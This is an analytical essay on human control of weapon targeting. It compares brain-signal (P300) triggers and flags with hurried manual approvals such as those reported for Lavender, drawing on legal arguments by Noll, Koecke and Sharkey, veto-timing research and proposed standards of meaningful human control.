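The researchers used recordings of the brain's magnetic fields to predict whether a participant would miss a dot. They were right 59 percent of the time almost as soon as the dot appeared and 65 percent of the time as it came closer, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

An alarm with 65 percent accuracy would be a nuisance if it interrupted the reviewer. If the reviewer's attention lapses in 50 of 1,000 reviews, and the alarm is equally accurate for lapses and normal reviews, it would catch about 33 lapses and give about 330 false alarms. It could still help an army choose which decisions to check again. Rechecking the roughly 365 flagged reviews would cover about 33 of the 50 lapses, whereas rechecking the same number chosen at random would cover about 18.

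Magnetic scanners of this kind are also too cumbersome for a command post. Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a change in the brain's alpha rhythm sometimes preceded errors and misses. Electrodes on the scalp can record this rhythm, but it is a coarser signal. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* reports tests with professional air traffic controllers, whose work is closer to a long shift of target review than watching dots is.

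A fall in detections is also hard to interpret. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, explain that over time people may become less able to distinguish targets from other things, or less willing to report them. A break might restore a tired reviewer's ability to distinguish targets, but it may do little for one who notices a problem and approves the target anyway.

An army can measure the same decline without a cap by planting nominations it knows to be right or wrong. The letter-watching test lasted about 15 minutes, and the researchers scored each person's vigilance by comparing the corrected hit rate in the first and last quarters. An army could make the same comparison over a shift. The result would come too late to prevent a particular lapse, but it would show how long a shift can last before reviewers start letting errors through.

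## What each confirmation is a judgment about

Even a reviewer who stays alert and makes no mistakes may be answering only a small part of what someone must decide before a strike. There are four questions:

1. What is in the image? It might show a launcher, a water truck or a man with a rifle.
2. Who or what is it in law? Koecke points out that a soldier must tell apart members of regular armies, members of irregular forces, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting and civilians who are not. Only the last group is protected from attack, and two men with the same clothes and the same rifle can belong to different groups.
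3. How much civilian harm would the attack cause, and would it be excessive compared with the military advantage?
4. Should the attack go ahead now? The law allows attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them. Waiting ten minutes might let a bus drive past, or it might let the launcher fire.

The table compares what a P300 and the 20-second check reported for Lavender contribute to each answer.

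| Question | P300 | 20-second check of a man's sex | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is in the image? | Something resembled what the operator was looking for | The person is male | A clear view of the object and its surroundings |
| Who or what is it in law? | Nothing, unless appearance settles it | Almost nothing | Conduct, membership of a force, current use of a building |
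| What civilian harm is expected? | Nothing | Nothing | Who is nearby and what the weapon would do to them |
| Should the attack go ahead now? | Nothing | Nothing | The current situation and the likely result of waiting |

Appearance is sometimes enough to show whether someone or something is a lawful target. A gunner who recognises an enemy tank in open desert also recognises that it is a lawful target. It is much harder to tell by looking whether a man in civilian clothes is one.

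### The man who shot a wolf

Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) gives the example of a man firing a rifle. Soldiers may take him for an enemy, but a quick look around might show that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats. In an earlier version, which Koecke quotes, the man is out of uniform near an army platoon and has just killed the wolf.

Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, uses the case to illustrate the weaknesses of fast, automatic thinking. People thinking this way settle on one interpretation without looking for others, ignore missing evidence, and invent intentions to fit what they see. For example, people loading muckrakes onto a truck appear to be loading rifles. Sharkey took these ideas from general psychology and did not test them on soldiers, but they describe the mistake well.

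Suppose software picks a man out of a video because he is holding a rifle, and the operator has been looking for armed people.

With a neural trigger, the operator sees a cropped picture of the man for a fifth of a second. The operator's brain responds to the rifle, the computer classifies the response correctly, and the machine gun fires. Every part of the system has worked. The picture did show an armed man, so a more accurate classifier would only make his death more certain. A wider picture that included the goats might not save him either, because the operator was looking for weapons and would still see the rifle.

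With a neural flag, the same response sends the picture to a reviewer. If the screen shows only the cropped picture of a man firing a rifle, the reviewer could study it for five minutes and still not see the wolf. A reviewer who can turn the camera or replay the previous minute may find the wolf almost immediately.

A hurried approval goes wrong differently, because a reviewer who checks only the target's sex approves a man without considering the rifle. Twenty seconds might well have been enough to look around, so the reviewer's instructions matter here at least as much as the time limit.

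In a full review, someone asks where the man is aiming, whether he has fired at the platoon and whether he is acting with anyone else. If doubt remains about whether he is a civilian, Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to treat him as one. The review can still fail if the wolf is lying behind a wall or the recording begins after the shot, and a platoon that believes it is under fire may have no time for a review. But only in this procedure, out of the four, is someone supposed to look for an innocent explanation.

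Even if the man were a fighter, the third and fourth questions would still be open. His children might be in the field behind him, in the machine gun's line of fire. The brain response and the check of his sex would be the same whether or not they were there.

### Noll's argument that the law needs language

Noll (2014), in *Weaponising Neurotechnology*, argues that an operator cannot apply the law through a brain response of this kind, however good the view is. On that argument, a better view would not be enough, though the wolf case might suggest it would.

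Gregor Noll, a professor of international law at Lund University, distinguishes perceiving a possible threat from recognising its status. Perception is enough when a sensor on a military jet detects ultraviolet light from an approaching missile and a computer releases decoys, because the missile's status is not in doubt. A person on a battlefield could be an enemy, an ally or a civilian, so a soldier has to compare what he sees with a set of criteria.

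Proportionality demands more, because the attacker has to use imagination to anticipate a loss and then decide whether it is excessive in relation to a military gain. Dead civilians and a destroyed launcher have no common unit, so he must reason about the value of each. Noll finds it hard to see how anyone could do this unconsciously and at the speed such a weapon needs. He concludes that the operator cannot apply the law unless a superior reviews every target before the attack, and such a review would use up the time the weapon was built to save.

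Noll also gives language a separate role. Armed forces have commanders talk with legal advisers because nobody can write distinction and proportionality as a script for a computer to follow. In the conversation, one person can say that a risk is too high and the other can ask why. With a brain response, the next person receives a score without any reasoning they could examine or dispute.

Some of Noll's supporting claims are weaker than this. He concedes too much when he accepts that weapons of this kind would be compatible with the law if human thought is nothing more than signals in the brain. Even if every judgment is a pattern of brain activity, a computer that detects the brain's response to a rifle has not detected a judgment about proportionality, which requires weighing civilian lives.

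The abstract of the published version of *Weaponising neurotechnology* also states that applying the law presupposes cognition "embodied in one single human being". Armies already divide the perceiving and thinking among several people, and the commander who decides may never have seen the target. If the law required one person to do all of it, much ordinary targeting would not comply. The argument about language is less vulnerable to this objection, because these people use language to combine what each of them knows.

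Another difficulty is that Noll says in a footnote that applying proportionality correctly ultimately depends on an aesthetic judgment. If so, a commander might reach the right answer by a trained sense of what is excessive, without an argument in words. Noll could reply that people discuss aesthetic judgments and sometimes change them after someone points out something they had missed. But then language matters mainly because it lets others correct the judgment, and less because every judgment has to be made of words.

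### Koecke's reply

Koecke objects that soldiers in the heat of combat don't deliberate in the way Noll demands. They don't put the law into words or discuss it before they shoot, yet nobody concludes that they can't apply it. She cites the Red Cross commentary on the Additional Protocols, which allows a "fairly broad margin of judgment" on proportionality and treats it mainly as a matter of common sense and good faith. She thinks people may even be able to estimate proportionality subconsciously.

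The reply is convincing against the view that a judgment must be put into words, even silently. A soldier who holds his fire because a child has run into the street has respected the law, even if he did not think in words.

It does less to defend the neural trigger, because this soldier changed his decision when the situation gave him a reason to. The operator in the wolf case had no chance to do that. His response to the rifle would have been much the same if a child had been beside it, and the computer was not set up to detect a response to the child. Koecke reaches a similar view by the end of her article, where she asks that the operator be able to step back from his action and respond to reasons. Her requirement is close to Noll's inner deliberation, except that she does not require the deliberation to be in words.

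The two also differ less than they seem to on what should happen later. Noll's ideal is that someone can at least reconstruct and justify a soldier's decision in words afterwards. The soldier who spared the child could explain his decision, but an operator whose brain response fired a gun could explain only what he had been told to look for, as he would have no decision of his own to describe. This test is imperfect for conscious decisions too. If Sharkey is right that people invent coherent stories when they think fast, a soldier may partly invent his explanation of a shot he fired in half a second.

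Noll's argument also counts against the hurried click, although he doesn't discuss it. The reviewer is conscious, has language and could deliberate, but in those 20 seconds he considers only whether the target is a man. If no one else has weighed the expected harm, his click applies the principle of proportionality no better than a P300 does.

### Whether trained recognition can replace judgment

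Soldiers learn to recognise things quickly and accurately, and much of what looks like judgment in an experienced person may be recognition. Sharkey himself accepts that people need automatic processes for skills such as tennis. But a tennis player sees where every ball lands and can adjust the next stroke, while a targeting officer may never find out that a dead man was a goatherd. Years of practice could therefore make the officer faster and more confident without making him better at telling goatherds from fighters.

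Koecke describes a simulated test in which a soldier's brain responds to targets in a rapid stream of images, and he then goes through the same situations again consciously. If the two sets of answers agree in all or nearly all cases, someone could argue that his subconscious can be trusted to act for him. Koecke doesn't accept this as sufficient control. The test also compares the soldier only with himself. If he sees the same cropped pictures both times, he will take the goatherd for an enemy twice, and this will count as a success. To catch the mistake, he would need the full file for the second round, and another person would need to know the right answer.

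Noll imagines a more ambitious version, which he does not recommend. In it, researchers would record the brain activity, eye movements and spoken legal judgments of a large group of experts in the law of war while they work through simulated attacks. The researchers would do the same with non-experts and use the differences to write software that imitates the experts. The experts would then correct the software's mistakes over many further simulations. Once in use, the software would handle standard cases alone and pass unusual ones to a commander with a legal adviser.

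This would capture far more than a P300 does, because it would include what the experts said and cover legal questions from the beginning. It could still fail in a case like the wolf one, because a man firing a rifle near soldiers doesn't look unusual. The software would have to detect the wolf to identify this as a case for the commander, and once it had detected the wolf, the case would no longer be difficult.

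An army could also try to put more of the law into the operator's instructions by having him look only for launchers with no civilians nearby. This would be an improvement, and he might become good at it. But he could respond only to civilians he can see, so he would miss a family asleep in the next building. He also couldn't tell from any picture how much the army would gain by destroying the launcher. If a commander decided beforehand that destroying it was worth up to three civilian deaths, the commander would have judged proportionality, leaving the operator only to count people.

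Trained recognition can therefore substitute for judgment where the legal answer follows from what is visible, as with the tank in the desert, but not where the answer depends on facts outside the image or on how much weight those facts deserve.

### The case for the brain response over the click

None of this makes the reviewer's click a better judgment. Carrying a weapon is some evidence that a person is a fighter, but being male is very little evidence when nearly everyone on the list is a man. A soldier who has learned to spot weapons also draws on experience when he looks at an image. His recognition of a rifle involves more human perception of something that matters than a reviewer's confirmation that the target is male.

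A brain-response confirmation can be more informative than a check of the target's sex. Suppose the classifier wrongly marks 39 percent of unarmed people, as in the harder version of the US Army experiment, and correctly marks 85 percent of armed people. A confirmation would then roughly double the odds that a person is armed. By contrast, if all the real fighters on a list are men and five of every 100 wrong nominations are women, confirming that a target is male would raise the odds that the nomination is right by only about 5 percent.

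The first figure concerns whether a person is armed, and the second whether he belongs on the list. A fighter may be unarmed when he appears on camera, and the goatherd had a rifle. Still, where few civilians carry weapons, a commander would probably learn more from evidence that doubles the odds that someone is armed than from confirmation that he is a man.

The advantage disappears when there is nothing relevant to see, as in the reported night attacks on the homes of men Lavender had marked. An operator looking at the roof of a house would have no weapon to recognise.

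The comparison also depends on giving the two people different tasks. The brain response has the advantage in this case because the operator was asked a better question. A reviewer with a button could spend the same 20 seconds looking for a weapon, and could also report the goats.

### When other people answer the remaining questions

Expecting one confirmation to answer all four questions would be unfair if other people have already answered three of them. Merel Ekelhof's *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) shows how much they may have done. It describes a NATO process in which control is spread over many decisions, most of them made long before anyone fires. Ekelhof took part in targeting courses and war games and spoke with more than fifty military practitioners.

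NATO's governing council approves broad sets of targets and imposes political limits. The commander turns these into specific tasks, including restrictions on collateral damage. Staff then analyse, vet, validate and prioritise possible targets before matching each one with a weapon or some other means of affecting it. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90 percent of all targeting work.

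Suppose this process has approved an attack on a radar station. Staff have established that the enemy uses it, estimated the harm to people living nearby, and chosen a weapon and a time of day to reduce that harm. The last person only has to confirm that this is the right radar station and that nothing important has changed. A quick click may be enough to confirm that it is the right station, and so, in principle, may a brain response.

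The man with the rifle appeared a moment ago, so he was never on a target list and nobody could have examined his status in advance. A commander could only have made a rule for people like him, for example that soldiers should treat anyone carrying a weapon in the area as an enemy. The operator, recognizing the rifle, would then apply the rule correctly and kill the man, who is a goatherd. The mistake would be in the rule, which treats carrying a weapon as proof of being a fighter.

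Approving a whole list in advance, as the Israeli army reportedly did with the list Lavender generated, has the same weakness, because later reviewers cannot assume that anyone established each man's status.

If the confirmation doesn't fire the weapon, other people can still answer the remaining questions afterward. This is what a neural flag is for, and Noll's superior who reviews every target would serve the same purpose. Noll expects that superior to be under pressure, because the brain reading will seem to have scientific authority and every minute of thought will slow a system the army bought for its speed. If the superior gives in, the last three questions remain unanswered.

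The later reviewer also needs more information than the first one had. Lubell and Al-Khateeb (2022), in *Cyborg Soldiers*, imagine a system in which AI analyses what a soldier sees, identifies threats and sends its findings to the soldier's brain and to the commanders. The commanders would have more time than the soldier and perhaps a lawyer present. But if they receive only the finding "armed man", they know less than the soldier, who can look around.

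When the work is divided, each person may assume someone else has dealt with the difficult part. Ekelhof quotes a warning from US Air Force doctrine that staff absorbed in daily routine can slip into "blind target servicing". The approval record could list who answered each of the four questions and what they relied on, so that a missing answer, such as one on expected civilian harm, would be hard to overlook.

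The record should also show when each person gave their answer, because some answers go out of date much sooner than others. A radar station may remain a lawful target for months, but the number of people standing next to it can change in a minute. The last check before a strike is most valuable if the person making it looks for such changes. An operator whose brain is responding to the radar station is not looking for them, and neither is a reviewer who only compares the building with its label.

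## Whether the person can still withhold the strike

A reviewer who notices at the last moment that a bus has stopped beside the target can save its passengers only if the reviewer can still stop the attack. With manual approval or a neural flag, the reviewer can do so by not clicking, but a neural trigger removes that option because the brain response is itself the order to fire.

### From image to shot

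The timeline below is approximate because it combines figures from different experiments. No one has reported building a neural trigger, and the times given for one come from Koecke's description and the US Army's laboratory recordings.

| Time after the image appears | Event | Last moment to stop the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0 ms | The operator can still shut the system down | Neural trigger |
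| 0 ms | The image appears | |
| 200 ms | At five images a second, the next image replaces it | |
| 200–250 ms | An early brain signal that some researchers link to awareness peaks | |
| 250–500 ms | The response that would set off a neural trigger occurs | |
| About 400 ms | Responses to armed and unarmed people begin to differ | |
| 515–603 ms | Army volunteers press a button for an armed person | |
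| 1,000 ms | The army's classifier has its full recording | |
| About 14 s | A participant in the vehicle simulator confirms a flagged target | Neural flag, just before the click |
| About 20 s | A reviewer clicks, as reported for Lavender | Manual approval, just before the click |

The 14 seconds cover the whole search, not the time since one particular image appeared. Other people, such as the crew that receives the order, may also be able to stop a strike after the click.

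Koecke's soldier can leave the system whenever he likes, so he can prevent a shot by shutting it down before the image appears. Once he has seen the image, it is too late for anything he learns from it to stop the shot.

The neural trigger also saves less time than its description suggests. If it fired before about 400 milliseconds, it would shoot at armed and unarmed people alike. The army volunteers took 603 milliseconds to press a button when they had to tell the two apart, so the trigger would fire at most about 200 milliseconds sooner. If it used the full one-second recording, as the army's classifier did, it would fire about 400 milliseconds after the volunteers pressed the button.

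Better accuracy would take even longer. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a paper by researchers who build such systems, recommends combining several readings because a single one is not reliable enough. At two images a second, each additional look adds half a second. The paper also reports that classifiers did worse when objects faded in or moved than when they appeared suddenly, because the computer could no longer determine exactly when the person had seen them. The same problem would arise with a man walking slowly out from behind a wall.

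### Whether awareness comes in time

Koecke holds that the P300 occurs before the soldier is aware of the target. Psychologists disagree about how the P300 is related to awareness, but much of their dispute is about whether it accompanies awareness or follows it.

Ye, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *The P3 Reflects Awareness and Can Be Modulated by Confidence*, showed people barely visible shapes. The P300 was larger when people reported seeing something, even when the analysis included only confident answers. This fits the view that the P300 accompanies awareness. But Pitts, Metzler and Hillyard (2014), in *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception*, point out that researchers have to ask people what they saw, so a signal that seems to mark awareness may partly come from preparing the answer.

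Chen, Cheng and Hsieh (2022), in *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts*, studied the P3b, the part of the P300 that targets evoke. Participants had a poorer experience of the images when they did not have to report them, but this did not affect the size of the P3b. Chen and colleagues conclude that the P3b reflects processing after perception. In that case, awareness may arise earlier, perhaps with a signal at the back of the head. *Processing of masked and unmasked emotional faces under different attentional conditions* reports that this signal peaks 200 to 250 milliseconds after the image appears.

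Even if the operator becomes aware of the man with the rifle at 200 milliseconds, the neural trigger leaves too little time for a veto. If the gun receives its order at 400 milliseconds, the operator has 200 milliseconds to notice that the man is aiming at a wolf, change his mind and cancel the shot. Stopping an action takes about that long on its own. *Partial response electromyography as a marker of action stopping* cites an experiment in which muscle activity died down 165 milliseconds after a stop signal, while the standard estimate of stopping time was 244 milliseconds. If awareness comes with the P300 or after it, the operator has even less time, or none.

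The operator has no way to stop the shot. A person cancels a movement by holding back a muscle, but the neural trigger doesn't need a movement, so the operator would have to suppress a brain response that is already under way.

### The point of no return

*The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues, 2015) reports the best-known measurement of how late people can change their minds. The measurement used the readiness potential, a slow change in the brain's voltage. Unlike the P300, the readiness potential comes before a voluntary movement, and it can begin more than a second ahead.

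Ten people played a game against a computer. When a light turned green, they could press a floor button with one foot whenever they liked. They won a point if the light was still green and lost one if it had turned red. In the first stage, the light turned red at random times. The researchers then trained a classifier on the brain recordings, and for the rest of the game the computer turned the light red when it detected a coming movement. Before the last stage, the researchers told the participants about the predictions and asked them to be unpredictable. Electrodes on the calf showed when the leg began to move.

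When the red lights came on at random, about two-thirds of trials ended with a button press the computer had not predicted. This fell to about one-third once the computer was reading the brain signal. In roughly 20 percent of trials, people pressed the button even though the light had turned red. In another 15 percent, the leg muscle became active but they stopped before the button went down.

People almost never moved if the light had turned red more than 200 milliseconds before the muscle would have become active. The computer did make predictions that early. In 40 percent of the later trials, it recorded its predictions without changing the light, and many of these came more than 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active. When the light did change that early, people apparently cancelled the movement without a visible twitch.

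Schultze-Kraft and colleagues therefore put the point of no return at about 200 milliseconds before the movement begins. After that, people could not avoid starting to move, but they could still sometimes avoid pressing the button, because the whole movement took 316 milliseconds on average.

When participants tried to be unpredictable, they did not evade the computer measurably more often, and their readiness potentials looked the same as before. Maoz reports a similar result from electrodes inside the skull in *Tracking the emergence of intentions in the human motor cortex*. People had only a limited ability to steer the activity of their motor cortex, even when doing so would have helped them in a competition. Neither experiment tested the P300, but both give reason to doubt that an operator could learn to hold back a brain signal on demand.

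Estimates of the point of no return vary. *Probing for Intentions* cites one, from a different method, of about 130 milliseconds before the action. Maoz could detect a commitment to act about 250 milliseconds beforehand, and people said they were already aware of their decision by then.

A more serious challenge is that the early signal may not be a decision to move. In *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, Jeay-Bizot compared recordings made before people pressed a button to change a slide with recordings made before the slide changed by itself. A classifier could tell them apart only from about 100 milliseconds before the movement. Some people in the floor-button game may therefore have had no decision to cancel when the light turned red. The paper is a preprint that had not yet been revised in response to reviews. Even if the finding is right, a red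 light in the last 200 milliseconds still came too late to keep the leg from moving.

None of these differences matters for a reviewer who takes 20 seconds over a target, because he can change his mind until the last fraction of a second. A gunner who presses a button as fast as the army volunteers did, at 603 milliseconds, is committed by about 400 milliseconds if the same limit applies to his finger, which is hardly later than with a neural trigger. But he can choose to wait when something looks odd, while the operator of a neural trigger can't slow down his own P300 to take another look.

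The experiment is a limited guide to targeting. The participants had nothing important at stake and no reason to press at one moment rather than another. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites experiments in which the readiness potential found with arbitrary choices seemed to be missing with more deliberate ones. A computer might therefore be unable to predict a considered approval from that signal, although there would presumably still be a point after which the reviewer could not stop his finger. The participants also had a red light as their signal to stop, whereas a reviewer has to find his own reason to stop, which can take far longer than stopping does.

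The Berlin researchers conclude in *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* that a signal such as the readiness potential should not trigger any critical action, because the faster response removes the person's chance to reconsider. Their case is even stronger for the P300, since a person can have one in response to a rifle without intending to shoot, while a person with a readiness potential is at least likely to be preparing to act.

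### A missing veto and an unused one

With a neural trigger, the soldier cannot veto a particular shot. He can shut down the whole system, but usually only after he sees something go wrong. Suppose the gun fires at an unarmed person and he needs one second to switch it off. At two images a second, two more appear in that time. If both show unarmed people, and the classifier mistakes 39 percent of such people for targets, as it did in the army experiment, it has a 63 percent chance of ordering at least one more burst.

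Koecke mentions that it would help to cap how many targets the gun may shoot within a given time. If the gun could engage only one target every ten seconds, he could shut it down before the next burst. This would not help the person it had already shot, and Koecke considers the lack of a veto over each individual shot decisive for the legal question.

A reviewer who has approved every target still has a veto, because the "reject" button works. That veto may still prevent a mistaken strike, even if he has never used it. After approving a thousand plausible targets, he might well reject the next one if it were plainly a hospital. His record can't show whether he would, since he may never have been shown such an obvious error.

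Even a hurried review could save many lives on a long list. Suppose a list has 37,000 names, as Lavender's reportedly did, and one in a thousand is an obvious error, such as a small child. If reviewers catch four out of five of these, they save about 30 people. But if 10 percent of all the names are errors, the reviewers still approve more than 3,600 of them.

The veto offers no protection if the file omits the reason to use it or the reviewer has no time to open the file. It offers little if another officer can approve the name after a refusal, or if the reviewer expects a reprimand for every rejection and so rejects only the most obvious mistakes.

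An army can fix each of these problems without changing the weapon, by giving the person more time and access to the files, and by making a refusal final until someone produces new evidence. Adding a missing veto requires redesigning the weapon, and the possible redesigns differ mainly in how much they slow it down.

### A delay for cancelling

The simplest fix is to delay firing while the operator looks at the selected image again, with a finger on a cancel button.

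Someone looking for a reason not to shoot would need at least as long to press a button as the army volunteers needed for a figure they were already looking for. With a delay of 600 milliseconds, the shortest that would be useful and still too short for many people, a gun triggered by a brain response at 400 milliseconds would fire at 1,000. A gunner with an ordinary button would have fired at 600. The delay is three times as long as the 200 milliseconds saved by the neural trigger.

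The stream of images would also have to stop during the delay. At five images a second, three more would appear before the operator could cancel, and he might respond to the wrong one. Even with the stream stopped, the gun would fire if the operator had lost concentration and didn't cancel.

Developers of medical devices have considered a similar safeguard. *Help, hope, and hype* (Clausen, 2017), a paper by specialists in brain-controlled prostheses, proposes that any semi-autonomous system should include a "veto control", which the trade newsletter Neurotech Reports describes as an emergency stop. This makes sense for a robotic hand, because a patient can see it closing too tightly and stop it, but there is no useful way to stop a machine-gun burst partway through.

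With a manual control, the delay can be part of the movement. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* describes how people could still halt a movement they had partly begun, until the force on a sensor crossed a threshold. If a gunner had to hold down a fire button for half a second, he could use this ability to withhold the strike by letting go before then, without needing electrodes.

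With a slow weapon, a delay that leaves time for a veto does no harm. If an operator can redirect or abort a missile during a ten-minute flight, he has ten minutes to change his mind. But saving 200 milliseconds before such a flight would be pointless. A neural trigger could be useful only at close range, where everything happens within a second or two, and a delay long enough for a veto removes the speed advantage that justifies using one.

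A system that acts quickly, without giving the person a chance to veto, is easier to defend when a false alarm does little harm. Gielas, a researcher affiliated with the University of Cambridge, describes a system that would detect a soldier's intention to manoeuvre and start evasive measures before he moved. A mistake might cause a needless swerve, but it would not by itself cause anyone to be shot.

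### Conscious review after a neural flag

If the brain response only flags a target, the weapon can't fire as quickly as it would if that response triggered the shot. Flagging can still save a lot of time, because most of a search is spent finding the target and very little is spent pressing the button.

The best evidence comes from the vehicle simulator tested by Ries and colleagues. Participants consciously chose among the flagged images and still finished 24 seconds sooner than with the camera. A neural trigger might save 200 milliseconds over a button, less than a hundredth of that time. A real system would probably save less than 24 seconds, because the researchers picked the images by hand.

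If the army adds a reviewer who approves whatever the brain signal picked, it has given him a veto he doesn't use. That is still better than having no veto, because he might stop the most obvious errors, and his superiors could later give him the time and information to stop others.

A 14-second procedure is no use to a soldier under fire. He can shoot on his own judgment, as soldiers do now, and would be at most a fifth of a second slower than the hypothetical machine.

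### The brain's error response

A third repair would use a second brain signal to cancel the first. According to Gielas, people who see a system make a mistake can produce a signal called an error-related potential. Experimenters have used such signals to correct AI systems and robots that were not weapons, but she describes the methods as early-stage and gives no figures for their speed or accuracy.

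In a weapon, the computer would first have to show the operator which target it had selected. The gun would then wait for his brain to respond and for the computer to classify the response. If this took another 400 milliseconds, the gun would fire at 800 milliseconds at the earliest, about 200 milliseconds later than if a gunner fired it with a button. It would still fire sooner than a gun that waited in case the operator pressed a cancel button.

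As an invented example, suppose the second signal detects 70 percent of the computer's mistakes but also cancels 20 percent of its correct selections. The share of unarmed people marked as targets would fall from 39 to about 12 percent. If the first reading confirmed 85 percent of armed people, only 68 percent would still be marked after the second. These results assume, optimistically, that the operator notices every mistake and that the two readings go wrong independently.

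The repair would work best when the computer has misread the operator. If his brain responded weakly to a woman with a shovel and the classifier counted that as a target response, he might register the mistake as soon as the screen showed her as selected. The repair would not protect the goatherd with the rifle, because the operator takes him for a fighter and sees nothing wrong when the computer selects him. An operator who has stopped paying attention also produces no error response, which the system would treat as agreement.

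It is also doubtful that a cancellation of this kind is a veto, because the operator chooses neither the error response nor the P300. The error response might prevent some wrongful shots, but one involuntary response would be cancelling another, and the operator would still have no chance to decide. Gielas also suggests monitoring soldiers for stress and passing a decision from an overloaded soldier to a calmer one, which at least leaves it with someone who can refuse.

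## What proposed standards of human control require

Campaigners, scholars and governments have proposed several conditions for human control of weapons, of which the power to refuse a strike is only one. They largely agree that someone must understand the target, the weapon and the surroundings, but disagree about whether that person has to be involved at the moment of attack and whether the law already requires any of this.

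### Information, action and accountability

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, in a paper on the UK's policy on autonomous weapons, and applied it to every individual attack. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a 2015 paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, gave its own list of conditions. Horowitz later ran the aircraft-identification experiment, and Scharre had led the drafting of the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons. The table gives both sets of conditions. The checks in its last column are illustrations and don't come from either paper.

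| Proposal | Condition | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Information: operators and planners know the target area, why this object was suggested as a target, the aim of the mission and the weapon's effects | Reconstruct what was on the screen and in the file at the time of approval |
| Article 36 | Action: an attack starts only if a human operator does something to start it | Have the operator do nothing in an exercise and see whether the weapon fires |
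| Article 36 | Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome | Find out what happened after known mistakes |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon | Ask operators to explain individual approvals and refusals |
| Horowitz and Scharre | They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful | Give a lawyer the same file and see whether it is enough to decide |
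| Horowitz and Scharre | Design, testing and training give people effective control of the weapon | Test trained crews on realistic errors |

Article 36's information condition is hard to meet when software nominates the targets, because the operator has to know why the software picked each one. The action condition is much easier to meet, since any click counts as an action. Horowitz and Scharre's standard is stricter on this point because it calls for a conscious and informed decision.

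Ekelhof, who traced how much work comes before the last approval in NATO targeting, objects that debates about human control focus too much on the person who releases the weapon. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud onto coordinates from headquarters can't see the building and may not know why it is a target, so as an individual he fails the information condition. Yet intelligence staff may have watched the building for weeks, and a lawyer may have reviewed the attack that morning.

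The pilot is the wrong person to test. Article 36's wording leaves some room to test someone else, since it also covers the people who plan the attack. But an inspector examining the whole process needs to find a particular person who checked why the target was nominated and whose doubts would have stopped the strike. Otherwise, an army could meet the standard just by showing that many offices were involved.

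### Sharkey's five levels of supervision

Sharkey's guidelines classify weapons by how the work is divided between the software and the person:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software provides a list of targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
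5. Software selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey accepts level 1, accepts level 2 only if the person really deliberates about the targets on the list, and rejects levels 3 to 5. He rejects level 3 because of automation bias, and level 4 because a short veto period makes that bias worse and leaves no time for thought.

Level 1 requires the commander to be fully aware of the situation in the target area at the time of the attack, and able to notice any changes since the planning. The commander must take an active mental part in the decision, with enough time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what else the attack might destroy. The commander must also have a quick way to suspend or abort the attack.

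These conditions are more useful than the level numbers. If software lists 500 targets and an officer approves 480 of them in an hour, the arrangement looks like level 2. If it shows the targets one at a time and the officer approves 480 at the same pace, it looks like level 3, though the officer has thought just as little. Someone at level 3 who spent half an hour on each nomination, with the full file, would come closer to Sharkey's ideal than the officer with the list. His objection to level 3 is therefore best read as a prediction about how people behave when software gives them an answer. The experiments on wrong advice support that prediction, but they don't rule out a procedure that could overcome the problem.

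### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, a 2018 paper by the philosophers of technology Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, gives a more abstract account. It adapts a theory of moral responsibility in which people control their actions if the process behind those actions responds to reasons and is their own. Applied to a machine and the people around it, the theory gives two conditions.

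Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. An engineer could test this in a simulation by changing one fact at a time. If a child appears beside the launcher and the attack goes ahead unchanged, the system doesn't track a reason that its commanders presumably care about. The system includes people as well as the weapon, so a weapon that can't recognise children might still meet the requirement if a crew member reliably stops such attacks.

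Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. An inspector could ask an army to name this person, then ask that person how often the software is wrong and what it gets wrong. The condition fails if the army can name only an officer who has never heard the error rate, even if he signed the order.

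The account doesn't require anyone to press a button, since a system could in principle track reasons well with nobody watching it. Pressing a button also doesn't ensure that the system tracks any reason to refrain. This focus on reasons improves on standards that only count human actions, but it makes the tracking condition hard to verify. Testers can add children, ambulances and goats to a simulation, but they can't test for facts they don't think of. People also disagree about which reasons matter and how much, especially when weighing civilian deaths against military gain.

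### Prediction as the aim of control

Jonathan Kwik, a legal scholar, proposed a standard closer to military practice in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022). Under it, commanders must be aware of the weapon, the target and the surroundings before an attack, choose a suitable weapon and settings (which soldiers call weaponeering), and limit where, when and against what the weapon operates (context control). These steps should let them predict what the weapon will do, and a commander who could predict the result can fairly be held accountable for it.

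An invented weapon that hunts for military trucks shows how the parts fit together. The expected number of attacks on civilian trucks is:

civilian trucks per km² per hour × area in km² × hours × share mistaken for military trucks

Suppose there are 0.1 civilian trucks per square kilometre per hour and the weapon mistakes 5 percent of them for military ones. If it searches 50 square kilometres for two hours, the expected number of wrong attacks is 0.5. If the commander limits the search to 5 square kilometres and half an hour, the expected number falls by a factor of 40 to 0.0125, or about one wrong attack in 80 missions, without any improvement in the software.

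But a commander can rely on this prediction only with current information about the area. If the police divert a busy road through it and there are ten times as many civilian trucks, the expected number rises to 0.125, or one for every eight missions. A commander who knew about the diversion could shrink the area again or cancel the mission, but one who didn't would be relying on an outdated prediction.

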